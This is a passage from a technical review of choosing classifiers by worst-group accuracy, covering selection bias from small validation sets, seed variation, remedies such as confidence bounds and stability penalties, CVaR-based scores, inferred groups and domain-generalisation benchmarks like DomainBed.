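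$$\Big[1 - \big(1-\Phi(z)\big)^{10}\Big]^{50}.$$

This equals one half at $z \approx -0.39$, so the winner's minimum is typically about 88.8%. That is 3.4 points above the average candidate's 85.4%, although all the candidates are equally good. On a new validation set, the winner's expected minimum would fall back to 85.4%.

The winner's score is also closer to the truth than the average candidate's, because the two errors partly cancel. With about 1,000 candidates the errors would cancel almost exactly, and with more the winner's score would be too high. Real candidates tend to fail on the same examples, so they share some of the chance error in their scores, which reduces the winner's advantage.

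Cawley and Talbot (2010) explain in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that when a developer optimises any score computed on limited data, some of the improvement comes from chance features of the sample. They divide a score's expected squared error into squared bias and variance, and argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias. An inaccurate score can still be used to select the right candidate, as long as that candidate scores highest.

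One experiment used 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and gradually adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters to reduce its cross-validation error. That error kept falling, but after 30 to 40 steps the average error on new data began to rise. Another experiment kept the training set fixed and chose the hyperparameters on 100 different validation sets. With 64 validation examples, some of the chosen models badly underfitted and others badly overfitted. With 256, the choices clustered much more closely around the best settings.

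The problem grows with the number of settings to tune. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version, which had a separate scale for every input, on 13 standard datasets. Although the flexible version could always reproduce the simple one, its test error was significantly lower on only one dataset and significantly higher on most. On the "heart" dataset, the flexible version had a better selection score than the simple one (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

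### How much data does a comparison need?

In the hospital example, B's advantage over C at Hospital 4 was 85% against 80%. If those are the true accuracies and the two models' errors are independent, the difference equals two standard errors when

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.20}{n}} = 0.05,$$

which gives $n = 460$. Hospital 4 supplies 5% of the images, so the developer would need about 9,200 validation images in total. The example had 2,000, of which 100 came from Hospital 4. With so few, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points, and C would match or beat B there about one time in five.

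Even 460 images would often be too few, because when the true difference equals two standard errors, the measured difference falls below that threshold about half the time. To pass it four times out of five, the developer would need about 900 images from Hospital 4, or 18,000 overall.

Comparing both models on the same images can reduce these numbers considerably. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference between them. If $p_B$ is the share of images that only B gets right and $p_C$ the share that only C gets right, the variance of the measured difference is

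$$\frac{p_B + p_C - (p_B - p_C)^2}{n}.$$

Models with independent errors would disagree on 29% of the images, so 460 images would again be needed. If they disagree on only 9%, with B alone right on 7% and C alone right on 2%, 140 images from Hospital 4 are enough, or 2,800 overall. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, use an equivalent formula in which the reduction in sample size depends on the correlation between the models' results. That correlation is 0.70 here, close to the median of 0.67 that they cite for methods that outline structures in medical images. The reduction is only available when both models have the same worst group, because otherwise the two minimums would come from different images.

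Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, show that real candidates are often too close to rank. They trained 50 models for each of the 20 combinations of five medical-imaging datasets and four network designs. The 50 models in each set differed only in the random initial weights of the final layer. Validation rank predicted test rank poorly, and models that did well on the validation set often did badly on the test set.

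They first computed a separate confidence interval for each model's accuracy and compared the intervals. By this standard, only two of the 1,000 models were distinguishable from the best in their set. The breast ultrasound dataset had just 78 validation images. With one design, the best model on that dataset had a validation error of 5.1%, and another model's error would have had to reach 21.8% before their intervals stopped overlapping.

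McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which two models disagree, distinguished many more models. For one design on abdominal scans, it distinguished the best of 50 models from 41 of the others, though part of that model's lead was probably luck. When the researchers used their first model as the reference, the test distinguished it from only seven others. All these comparisons used whole validation sets, and a single group would contain fewer images. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend combining several models rather than relying on one arbitrary choice.

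### When tuning for the worst group backfires

Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, tested how the amount of data affects tuning for the worst group. They simulated a problem with overlapping groups in which reducing total loss conflicts with reducing worst-group loss. The smallest group had unusual target values, and improving the fit on a larger group that overlapped with it could reduce total loss while increasing the smallest group's loss. They tuned four learning methods for either total loss or worst-group loss, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

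With 26,000 training points, tuning for either worst-group loss or total loss generally lowered that loss. The exception was Sleeping Expert, which makes each prediction with a model drawn at random from those it stored during training. Tuning it for worst-group loss lowered that loss only slightly and raised total loss substantially.

With 260 training points, worst-group tuning became unreliable. Sleeping Expert even had a higher worst-group loss when tuned for that loss than when tuned for total loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a noisy tuning criterion, which the method's randomness made noisier. They advise tuning for the measure of interest when there is enough validation data, and otherwise considering total loss, even if the worst group is the main concern. The smaller runs also had much less training data, so noise in tuning may not fully explain the result. The evidence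 is also limited to one artificial problem.

*Stylized Meta-Album* found a similar pattern on images when it varied the number of groups. The researchers used six datasets in which each group combined a subject with a visual style. They compared tuning a training method by plain accuracy with tuning it by worst-group accuracy, and measured worst-group accuracy on test data. With four groups, tuning by the worst group did better on five of the six datasets. With 16 groups it did better on three, and with 64 on only two. Many of the differences were small compared with their standard errors, but the trend is what one would expect if the worst-group score gets noisier as the number of groups grows.

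A large benchmark can hide this problem by including plenty of validation examples from rare groups. When Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for removing misleading cues in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, they deliberately gave the validation data the same severe imbalance as the training data. They conclude that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable.

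### Variation between seeds

More validation data does not remove the variation between training runs. Sanchez and colleagues studied how this affects claims that one method outperforms another. They added a term for each method's spread across seeds, $\delta$, to the squared standard error of the difference:

$$SE^2_{\text{total}} = SE^2_{\text{sampling}} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

Earlier medical imaging studies had found spreads between 0.2 and 2.4 points, and Sanchez and colleagues used one point for their simulations. With that spread, the standard error would be $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.4$ points even with unlimited test data. In the simulations, a difference of around one point was very likely to produce a false claim of superiority, however large the test set. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point difference in accuracy left more than a 5% chance of a false claim.

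This variation between seeds is noise when a developer is choosing between training settings, because the next model trained with the chosen setting will have a different seed. But a difference that the seed causes between two finished models is real and will persist. In Zaveri's experiments, which compared settings, results also reversed when the seeds changed. Sanchez and colleagues used seed estimates from datasets with a few hundred cases, so the spread in overall accuracy may be smaller on large test sets, but they expect it to remain substantial within subgroups.

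### Remedies and their costs

**Merging small groups.** The simplest remedy is to combine small groups so each estimate uses more examples. If the developer merges Hospitals 3 and 4, the combined group has 300 images, and the standard error of B's accuracy on its worst group falls from 3.6 to 1.9 points. But merging also gives C the highest worst-group accuracy, at 90.7%, compared with 88.3% for B and 76.7% for A, because C's 96% accuracy at Hospital 3 masks its weakness at Hospital 4.

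Leaving small groups out of the comparison also reduces the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise people the data already underrepresent. In Adult, a widely used income dataset, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one.

Averaging accuracy over the three worst groups avoids having to redefine the groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, tuning by this average gave the highest test worst-group accuracy on five of six datasets with 64 groups. On the bird images, it reached 94.2%, compared with 84.2% for tuning by the single worst group. The advantage was less consistent with 16 groups. With few groups, the average also hides a failure in any one of them.

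**Confidence bounds.** A developer can treat candidates as tied when their difference is within the expected noise. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to decide how many rounds of refinement to apply to a model. It stops when the worst-group score falls below the best score so far, $p^*$, by more than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

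where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the size of the worst group. For B's 85% on 100 images, the margin is seven points. A developer who adapted this rule to the hospital example would treat B and C as tied, reject A, and could then choose C for its higher pooled accuracy.

The rule's drawback is that it ignores real differences smaller than the margin. The margin must also grow when the developer makes many comparisons. Ten groups and 50 candidates give 500 estimates, and about 25 of their 95% intervals would miss the true value by chance. A simple correction that limits the chance of even one such error to 5% raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.89. This roughly doubles the margin, and shrinking it back to its original size would take about four times as much data.

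Bootstrapping, which resamples the validation data, is another common way to get an interval. Lum and colleagues show that the obvious version fails for measures of the gap between groups, because the estimate is already too high and the noise from resampling raises it further. Their corrected estimator removes both sources of inflation. On the Adult data, gaps that had seemed statistically significant no longer were after the correction.

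**Averaging over seeds.** In its Waterbirds experiments, *GRIT* (2025) used more seeds for the candidate settings that scored best. It first trained every setting with three seeds and scored each by validation worst-group accuracy. It then trained the top three settings with two more seeds, chose one by the average over all five, and trained that setting with ten new seeds for the final test. With 50 settings, this plan would take 156 training runs before the final test, compared with 50 for one seed per setting and 250 for five.

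If the spread between seeds is one point, averaging over five seeds reduces the error from this source to about 0.45 points. Averaging helps less when there are too few validation examples, because every run is scored on the same ones. If a group's 100 images are unusually hard, they will lower the average much as they lower each score.

**Stability-regularised cross-validation.** Cory-Wright and Gómez (2026), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, change the selection score itself. They divide the data into $k$ parts and measure the usual cross-validation error $h(\theta)$ for each setting $\theta$. They also measure instability, $\hat\mu(\theta)$, which is the largest average change in a model's loss when one part is left out of training. They then choose the setting that minimises

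$$h(\theta) + \lambda\,\hat\mu(\theta),$$

and use another layer of cross-validation to choose the weight $\lambda$.

On 13 real datasets, this reduced average test error by about 4% for sparse regression, which uses only a few of the available predictors, and by 2% for single decision trees. It did not improve XGBoost, which combines many trees. The new score selected the same XGBoost settings 92% of the time, probably because the models were already stable.

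The average gain for sparse regression comes mostly from one dataset of 44 examples, where the error fell by half. Across the other 12 datasets, the error hardly changed on average. The new procedure's larger benefit was a more accurate estimate of test error. Ordinary cross-validation understated the test error of sparse regression by 21.8% on average, and the new procedure understated it by only 0.9%.

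It can also require about 50 times as many model fits with five parts and ten possible values of $\lambda$, and it raised the average running time for sparse regression from 15 seconds to almost ten minutes. These experiments measured average squared error on numerical predictions and did not divide the data into groups, so they do not show whether a stability penalty would improve worst-group selection.

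## Does the rule help when the mix of groups changes?

When only the mix of known groups changes, a classifier's accuracy cannot fall below its accuracy on the worst group. Researchers can therefore test worst-group selection for this kind of change without collecting data under new conditions. They choose a model on validation data, measure its worst-group accuracy on test data from the same source, and compare that with the worst-group accuracy of models chosen by other rules. In these experiments, worst-group selection helps a great deal when the validation data have group labels, and class labels often work nearly as well. Results without either are much less consistent.

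### Group labels and class labels

Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models for their benchmark, compared rules for deciding when to stop training if the data have class labels but no group labels. They used each rule to pick a stopping point from a model's validation scores during training. They then compared the model's worst-group accuracy on test data at that point with its accuracy at the point picked by an oracle, which chose the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy.

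The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost relative to the oracle on three of the six datasets, and on average over all six. In CelebA, the model sorts photographs of celebrities by hair colour. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains pictures of cats and dogs.

| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
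| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracies on each class, with every class weighted equally. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

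Stopping training based on worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy gained 13.2 points on average. Using balanced accuracy gained 12.3 points, so most of the benefit came from giving rare classes equal weight. Taking the minimum added only 0.9 points, and results on single datasets varied by several points around their averages, so this difference is weak evidence that the minimum is better than the mean. Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy rose in line with the equal-weight mean over groups, which suggests that the two scores often favour similar models.

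The choice of rule mattered most where some groups were rare. On CheXpert, where the smallest group makes up 0.3% of the training images, stopping by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points. On MetaShift, where the smallest group makes up 8.6%, it lost 1.9 points, about the same as the best rule.

Group labels added little to model selection. When Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on the test data fell by less than two points on average across training methods. Idrissi and colleagues had earlier found a loss of more than 20 points when developers without group labels chose models by average accuracy instead.

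Class labels are a good substitute for group labels here because most of these datasets define a group as a combination of a class and some other attribute, so a weak group often lowers the accuracy of its class. They work less well when the weak group is a small part of its class. Blond men make up only 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training data, so they barely affect accuracy on that class. Worst-class accuracy had its largest loss on CelebA.

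In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, an experiment with the Waterbirds dataset, Mansouri (2026) cut waterbirds out of photographs with water backgrounds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The classifiers recognised 93.2% of the birds when the new background was also water, but only 40.6% when it was land. If 95% of the waterbirds in a validation set were on water, as in the Waterbirds training data, these classifiers would score about 90.6% on the whole class. A developer who looked only at class accuracy would have little reason to suspect a problem with land backgrounds.

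Choosing by the worst group or class can also make a classifier's positive predictions less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, where a class's precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct. Suppose 10% of patients are ill. If a model correctly classifies 60% of ill patients and 98% of healthy ones, 77% of its positive diagnoses are correct. A model that correctly classifies 85% of both has a worst-class accuracy of 85% instead of 60%, but only 39% of its positive diagnoses are correct. Yang and colleagues consider this trade-off alarming in medical diagnosis and advise against judging models by worst-group accuracy alone.

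### Selection in medical imaging

Fairness researchers in medical imaging have developed their own versions of the rule. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for this field, describes one called minimax Pareto selection. The developer first discards every candidate that another candidate dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every group and better on at least one. From the remaining candidates, called the Pareto front, the developer chooses the one with the best worst-group score. The first step only breaks some ties for that score, because a candidate with the best worst-group score can be dominated only by another with the same score. In the hospital example, none of the three models dominates another, so the developer picks B, as with the plain minimum.

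*Addressing Fairness Issues in Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Analysis* (2022), a review, describes an alternative in which the developer chooses the candidate closest to an ideal model, one that matches the best candidate for each group. For the hospitals, the ideal accuracies are 98, 95, 96 and 85%. This rule picks C, which is 6.5 points from the ideal in Euclidean distance, compared with 8.4 for B and 35.5 for A.

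The review specifies a normalised distance, and the choice of normalisation can change the ranking. If the developer divides each shortfall by the difference between the best and worst candidates at that hospital, C still wins but B now comes last. This is because B's three-point shortfall at Hospital 2 counts as much as A's 35-point shortfall at Hospital 4. The review treats both rules as idealised, and recommends that practitioners decide for each application how much overall performance they would give up for fairness.

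*MEDFAIR* scores each group by AUROC instead of accuracy, so the guarantee for changes in the mix no longer holds. Suppose a model gives healthy and ill patients risk scores of 0.1 and 0.3 at one hospital, and 0.5 and 0.7 at another. It ranks patients perfectly within each hospital, so its worst-group AUROC is 1. But it gives the second hospital's healthy patients higher scores than the first hospital's ill patients. With equal numbers of all four kinds of patient, its AUROC on the combined data is 0.75. A developer who selects by worst-group AUROC should therefore also check how scores compare between groups.

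### Why the worst 20% of examples is not a group

Ranking models by accuracy on their own worst examples gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. A developer without group labels might try this to protect every possible group. If the smallest group that matters makes up 20% of the data, for instance, the developer could choose the model with the highest accuracy on its own worst 20% of examples.

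The reason is that each answer is either right or wrong. Let $e$ be a model's overall error rate and $a$ the fraction of examples to examine. If $e$ is smaller than $a$, the worst fraction contains all the model's errors and some correct answers, so its error rate is $e/a$. If $e$ is at least as large as $a$, the worst fraction contains nothing but errors. Accuracy on the worst fraction is therefore

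$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{e}{a}\right).$$

This depends only on $e$ and never increases with $e$. So it can tie models at zero, but it cannot rank a model with more errors above one with fewer. In the hospital example, accuracy on the worst 20% is 70.25% for A, 67.5% for C and 60.25% for B. The rule picks A, which does no better than chance at Hospital 4. If the developer examined only the worst 5%, to match Hospital 4's share, all three models would score zero.

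Using loss instead of accuracy avoids this equivalence. Loss typically increases as the model assigns less probability to the right answer, so a model that makes few errors can still have a high loss if it makes them confidently. The average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR.

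Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) explain in *DORO* why this guarantee does not make CVaR a good selection score. CVaR is only an upper bound on worst-group loss, so the candidate with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group loss. The examples with the highest losses, which determine CVaR, may also just be mislabelled or unusual.

They tested the idea on CelebA, with 16 overlapping groups that combined hair colour with features such as sex, age and hairstyle. They trained networks with five methods for 30 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint after each pass. They then chose a checkpoint by one of four measures: worst-group accuracy, average accuracy, CVaR on the worst 20% of examples, or a version of CVaR that first discards the 0.5% of examples with the highest losses as likely outliers. They call worst-group selection the "oracle" because it needs group labels, but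 it used only validation data, so the comparison tests the rule directly.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. It compares standard training with methods that minimise either CVaR or $\chi^2$-DRO, a related measure that also emphasises high losses. Each of these two methods has a version that ignores likely outliers.

| Training method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by CVaR | Chosen by CVaR without outliers |
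|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR without outliers | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO without outliers | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

Selecting by worst-group accuracy beat selecting by average accuracy by 8 to 43 points. Selecting by the CVaR scores did slightly better than selecting by average accuracy for the two $\chi^2$ methods, worse for the other three, and much worse than worst-group selection for all five. One likely reason is that the worst 20% of examples is a much larger set than the group that needs protection. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training photographs, so the guarantee for groups of at least 20% does not cover them.

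The selection rule also changed which training method looked best. With worst-group selection, the version of CVaR training that ignores outliers beat standard training by 18 points, but standard training came first under the other three rules. The choice of checkpoint was especially important for the robust methods because their worst-group accuracy varied widely from one checkpoint to the next.

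On the original mix, worst-group selection lowered average accuracy only from 95.7% to 95.0% for standard training, but from 90.1% to 80.7% for $\chi^2$-DRO without outliers. The reported averages allow a rough estimate of how far the mix would have to change before the rule gave higher average accuracy. If blond men are the worst group and make up 0.85% of the data, their share would have to rise to about 8% for standard training and 18% for $\chi^2$-DRO without outliers. The required share was lowest for CVaR training, at about 3%.

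Zhai and colleagues doubt that a better score could solve the problem unless the developer assumes something about what the groups look like. They cite a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which implies that for any selection rule that uses no information about the groups, the groups can be defined so that the rule does no better than average accuracy.

### Describing subpopulations by their attributes

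Li and colleagues make such an assumption by having the developer choose attributes that could define a vulnerable subpopulation, such as age, region or year. The method looks for the worst subpopulation that these attributes can describe. The attributes can be continuous, and the method can combine them. Combinations matter because a model may do about equally well in every region and in every year, but badly in one region in certain years, as Li and colleagues found with a satellite-image classifier.

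Let $Z$ stand for the chosen attributes, and let $\mu_c(Z)$ be the expected loss of candidate $c$ on examples with those attributes. The score is the average of $\mu_c(Z)$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data:

$$T_\alpha(c) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu_c(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. The objective is again a CVaR, but the method averages losses over similar examples before selecting the worst ones. A single mislabelled image therefore has little effect unless other images with the same attributes also have high losses.

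The developer cannot observe $\mu_c(Z)$ directly, so the procedure estimates it in several steps:

1. Divide the validation data into parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the candidate's loss from the attributes.
3. Use this model to predict the losses in the part set aside, and average the highest fraction $\alpha$ of the predictions.
4. Correct for errors in the second model by adding the average difference between actual and predicted loss among the examples it places in the worst fraction.
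5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The hospital example shows the effect of averaging within attributes. Let $Z$ be the hospital and use the error rate as the loss. For a worst fraction of 5%, the score is the error rate at Hospital 4, so the rule picks B. For 20%, the error rates are 18.75% for A, 10.75% for B and 9.5% for C, so the rule picks C, whereas it picked A when the worst 20% was taken over individual examples.

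The fraction $\alpha$ sets where the score falls between the worst-group score and the average. B scores best when $\alpha$ is below about 11%, C between there and about 81%, and A above that. Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest group that the developer wants to protect.

A developer who finds it hard to pick a fraction can instead set a limit on the loss and work out how small a subpopulation can be before the model might exceed that limit. If the limit is a 10% error rate, C stays within it on every subpopulation that makes up at least 17.5% of the images. The minimum is 27.5% for B and about 49% for A.

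The method still depends on which attributes the developer has recorded so, like the rules for named groups, it can miss a weakness on portable machines if no attribute identifies them. Including every attribute doesn't solve this, because if $Z$ contains the whole image and its label, the method goes back to looking for the worst individual examples. Smaller subpopulations are also harder to measure, and the paper's bounds on the estimation error grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

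### A test on satellite images

Li and colleagues tried the score on four models that classify land use in satellite images into 62 categories. The test images were taken between 2016 and 2018, after the training and validation images. Three of the models were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, was first trained on 400 million images with text descriptions. Li and colleagues chose a version of it with about the same validation accuracy as the others.

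| Model | Validation accuracy (%) | Validation loss | Later accuracy (%) | Later accuracy in Africa (%) | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61 | 2.78 | 56 | 38 | 2.84 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61 | 2.78 | 53 | 33 | 3.50 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59 | 2.44 | 51 | 31 | 2.94 |
| DPN-68 | 61 | 2.75 | 53 | 31 | 3.55 |

Three of the models had indistinguishable validation accuracy. DenseNet IRM had the best average validation loss but the lowest accuracy on the later images. CLIP WiSE-FT had the best tail score when the images' recorded details were used as attributes, and it had the highest accuracy on the later images, both overall and in Africa, the worst region. Its advantage on the tail score grew as the subpopulations got smaller.

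This result is encouraging, but it is close to a single observation, because the main contrast is between one model with very different pretraining and three similar ones, whose later accuracies differ by only two points. A random choice would have picked the best of the four a quarter of the time. A developer who simply chose the model with the most pretraining data would also have picked CLIP WiSE-FT. Li and colleagues included it because earlier studies had already found it robust, so the test shows that the score can identify a model with a known advantage. Showing that the score predicts robustness in general would require many more models, including several with the same pretraining.

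The score may also reflect overconfidence. CLIP WiSE-FT and DenseNet ERM had the same average validation loss, but on later images from Africa, their losses were 3.08 and 5.41, although their accuracies differed by only five points. This gap suggests that DenseNet ERM gave very little probability to the right answer on many images it got wrong. That matters if people rely on the model's probabilities, but less if they use only the predicted category. The later images also came from different years, so they were more than a new mix of the old ones, and no guarantee about mixtures covers this result.

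In another test, the score gave no reason to choose a different model. Li and colleagues compared four models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as the others, both on average and on the worst subpopulations, including those as small as 5% of patients. But all four models had losses on the worst subpopulations of up to six times the average, so the score was more useful for showing that they shared this weakness than for choosing between them.

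### Inferring the groups

Another approach is to infer the groups with an algorithm, then select the classifier by its accuracy on the worst inferred group. GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, first trains a standard classifier and clusters the examples in each class by their similarity in the classifier's internal features. It then trains a second model with Group DRO to do well on the worst of these clusters. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* notes that GEORGE also picks the checkpoint with the best worst-cluster accuracy on validation data, so it needs no group labels at any stage.

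*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* infers groups from mistakes instead. It trains a classifier briefly, then splits each class into examples the classifier gets right and examples it gets wrong. It then trains the model to predict both the class and the side of the split, and can repeat these steps to make finer groups. The model's predictions assign each validation example to a group, and the method uses the lowest accuracy across these groups when choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints and the number of rounds.

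The method works best if the first classifier relies heavily on a misleading cue. Suppose the cue agrees with the class in 95% of examples, and the classifier follows the cue 98% of the time. Examples where the cue is misleading then make up 5% of the data but 72% of the mistakes:

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95} \approx 0.72.$$

If the classifier followed the cue only 80% of the time, they would make up 17% of the mistakes, and the inferred group would be mostly other examples.

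The next table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for standard training, GEORGE, the mistake-based method and Group DRO with true group labels. The last column shows how closely the inferred worst-group score followed the true one during training with the mistake-based method. A value of 1 means that the checkpoints rank in the same order on both scores.

| Dataset | Standard | GEORGE | Mistake-based | Group DRO with labels | Rank correlation |
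|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 0.87 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits | 0.0 | 76.4 | 72.9 | 78.5 | 0.90 |
| Digits with few 8s | 93.9 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 96.8 | 0.43 |

Both methods helped greatly where standard training did very poorly on one group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the mistake-based method came within about three points of Group DRO with true labels. GEORGE closed about half of the gap on Waterbirds but only about a quarter on CelebA. In the last dataset, the digit 8 is rare in training, but the first classifier already recognised many 8s, so its mistakes were a poor guide to the rare group, and the rank correlation fell to 0.43.

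These results support inferring groups more than they support selecting by them. Both methods use the inferred groups for training as well as selection, and the comparison doesn't show how the same training would have performed if selection had used pooled accuracy. The correlations also cover whole training runs, during which both scores may rise because the model is learning, so they don't show that the inferred score can rank finished candidates that are nearly equal. The inferred score is a poor estimate of true worst-group accuracy, too. After two rounds on CelebA, it was about 70% on validation data, while true worst-group accuracy was 86% on test data.

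An experiment by Mansouri shows that selection without group labels can do harm. Mansouri took a standard Waterbirds classifier and continued its training with a penalty that favoured keeping more Fisher information, which here measures how much evidence about the bird remains after discounting whatever the background could explain. Mansouri tried five penalty weights, including zero. The selection rule kept those with a validation loss within one standard error of the lowest, then chose the one that gave the most Fisher information in low-information subpopulations, which an algorithm had found without group labels.

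Over five seeds, choosing the weight by this rule raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 77.5% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 55.7% to 43.1% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 3.7 to 21.6 points). In every seed, the rule chose the same weight as validation loss alone, so the information score made no difference. The drop in worst-group accuracy therefore came from choosing by average loss among models that had gained accuracy on the other groups while losing it on the worst one.

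Group labels helped little when they were used only after the shortlist had been made. Mansouri also tried picking the weight with the best worst-group validation accuracy from the same shortlist, and the chosen models reached only 44.2%. The models without the penalty did better on the worst group, but most of them had probably been left off the shortlist because of their higher loss.

In a separate experiment, Mansouri reversed the order, first keeping only models whose worst-group validation accuracy was within two points of the best, then choosing among them by Fisher information. Worst-group accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 55.7% for standard training. The two experiments are not a controlled comparison, because this one used a different penalty scale and Mansouri designed the one that failed after seeing earlier test results. Mansouri concludes that improving worst-group accuracy requires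 group labels or a well-justified substitute. A developer with no group-labelled data to check the result and no target for Fisher information should leave the penalty at zero.

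## Does it help when the conditions were never seen in training?

The guarantee for known groups does not cover a fifth hospital that supplied no training data, so we need experiments to find out whether worst-group selection still helps there. In the most direct experiments, selecting classifiers by scores that give extra weight to the weakest source domain did not reliably beat selecting them by pooled accuracy, although gains of up to about one percentage point remain possible.

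### DomainBed and the three standard rules

Researchers in domain generalisation train a model on several source domains and test it on a domain that was absent from training. For years they chose hyperparameters in different ways, and some did not report how, so readers could not tell whether a new method or better tuning had produced a gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a shared test bed called DomainBed and compared three selection rules on it:

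- **Pooled validation** picks the setting with the highest pooled accuracy on the source domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles the source domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** picks the setting with the highest average accuracy on the domains left out in turn, then retrains on all of them. It assumes that the source domains and the new one are like random draws from one larger population of domains.
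- **Oracle selection** uses labelled data from the test domain. To limit this advantage, the researchers allowed it one look at each setting, at the end of training.

The study tested 20 random settings for each training method and test domain. The whole process was repeated three times, which required training 45,900 networks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of standard training on unseen domains. TerraIncognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and each camera location is a domain.

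| Selection rule | ColoredMNIST | TerraIncognita | Mean of five other datasets | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 52.0 | 47.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 46.2 | 73.2 | 63.8 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 52.7 | 74.3 | 68.9 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation came last, mostly because of ColoredMNIST, where it did worse than guessing between the two classes. This is probably because the colour cue is reversed in one domain. When that domain is one of the two source domains, each inner model is trained on one direction of the cue and validated on the other, so settings that make the model learn very little score better. On the other six datasets, leave-one-domain-out validation trailed pooled validation by only 0.8 points on average.

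The oracle results suggest that a better rule for choosing among the same settings could gain roughly 0.4 points on the five datasets in the fourth column and 5.5 on TerraIncognita. Where the possible gain is as small as 0.4 points, a comparison of selection rules will usually find no difference, even if one rule is better.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that anyone who proposes a training method also specify how to choose its settings. They did not conclude that pooled validation is the right rule. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses pooled validation because it keeps test information out of the choice, but suggests that it may not be the best guide and calls better selection an open research problem. A later version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* covers fourteen training methods instead of nine, but still three selection rules. None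 of these rules takes a minimum, so DomainBed does not test worst-group selection.

### A score that is half minimum

The most direct test comes from Zaveri, whose first study compared pooled accuracy with the half-mean, half-minimum score. It used two datasets with four domains each, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and a collection of product reviews (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods). Zaveri held out each domain in turn as the unseen one and calculated the score from leave-one-domain-out accuracies on the other three. A search algorithm tried 100 settings, guided by either pooled accuracy or the score. Zaveri then trained a new model with the best setting on all three source domains, and repeated the search ten times.

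On PACS, the half-minimum score changed balanced accuracy on the unseen domains by −0.121 points (95% interval, −1.025 to +0.828) and did better in five of the ten repetitions. On the reviews, the change was −0.344 points (−0.651 to −0.045), and the score did worse in nine of the ten. The loss on the reviews is small but fairly consistent, while the PACS result is compatible with either a modest gain or a modest loss.

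Selecting by the half-minimum score also hardly changed the lowest accuracy on any unseen domain, which may be a better measure than average accuracy for a rule meant to prevent bad failures. On PACS, the lowest accuracy was 52.9% with pooled selection and 53.0% with the half-minimum score. On the reviews, it was 79.85% with both.

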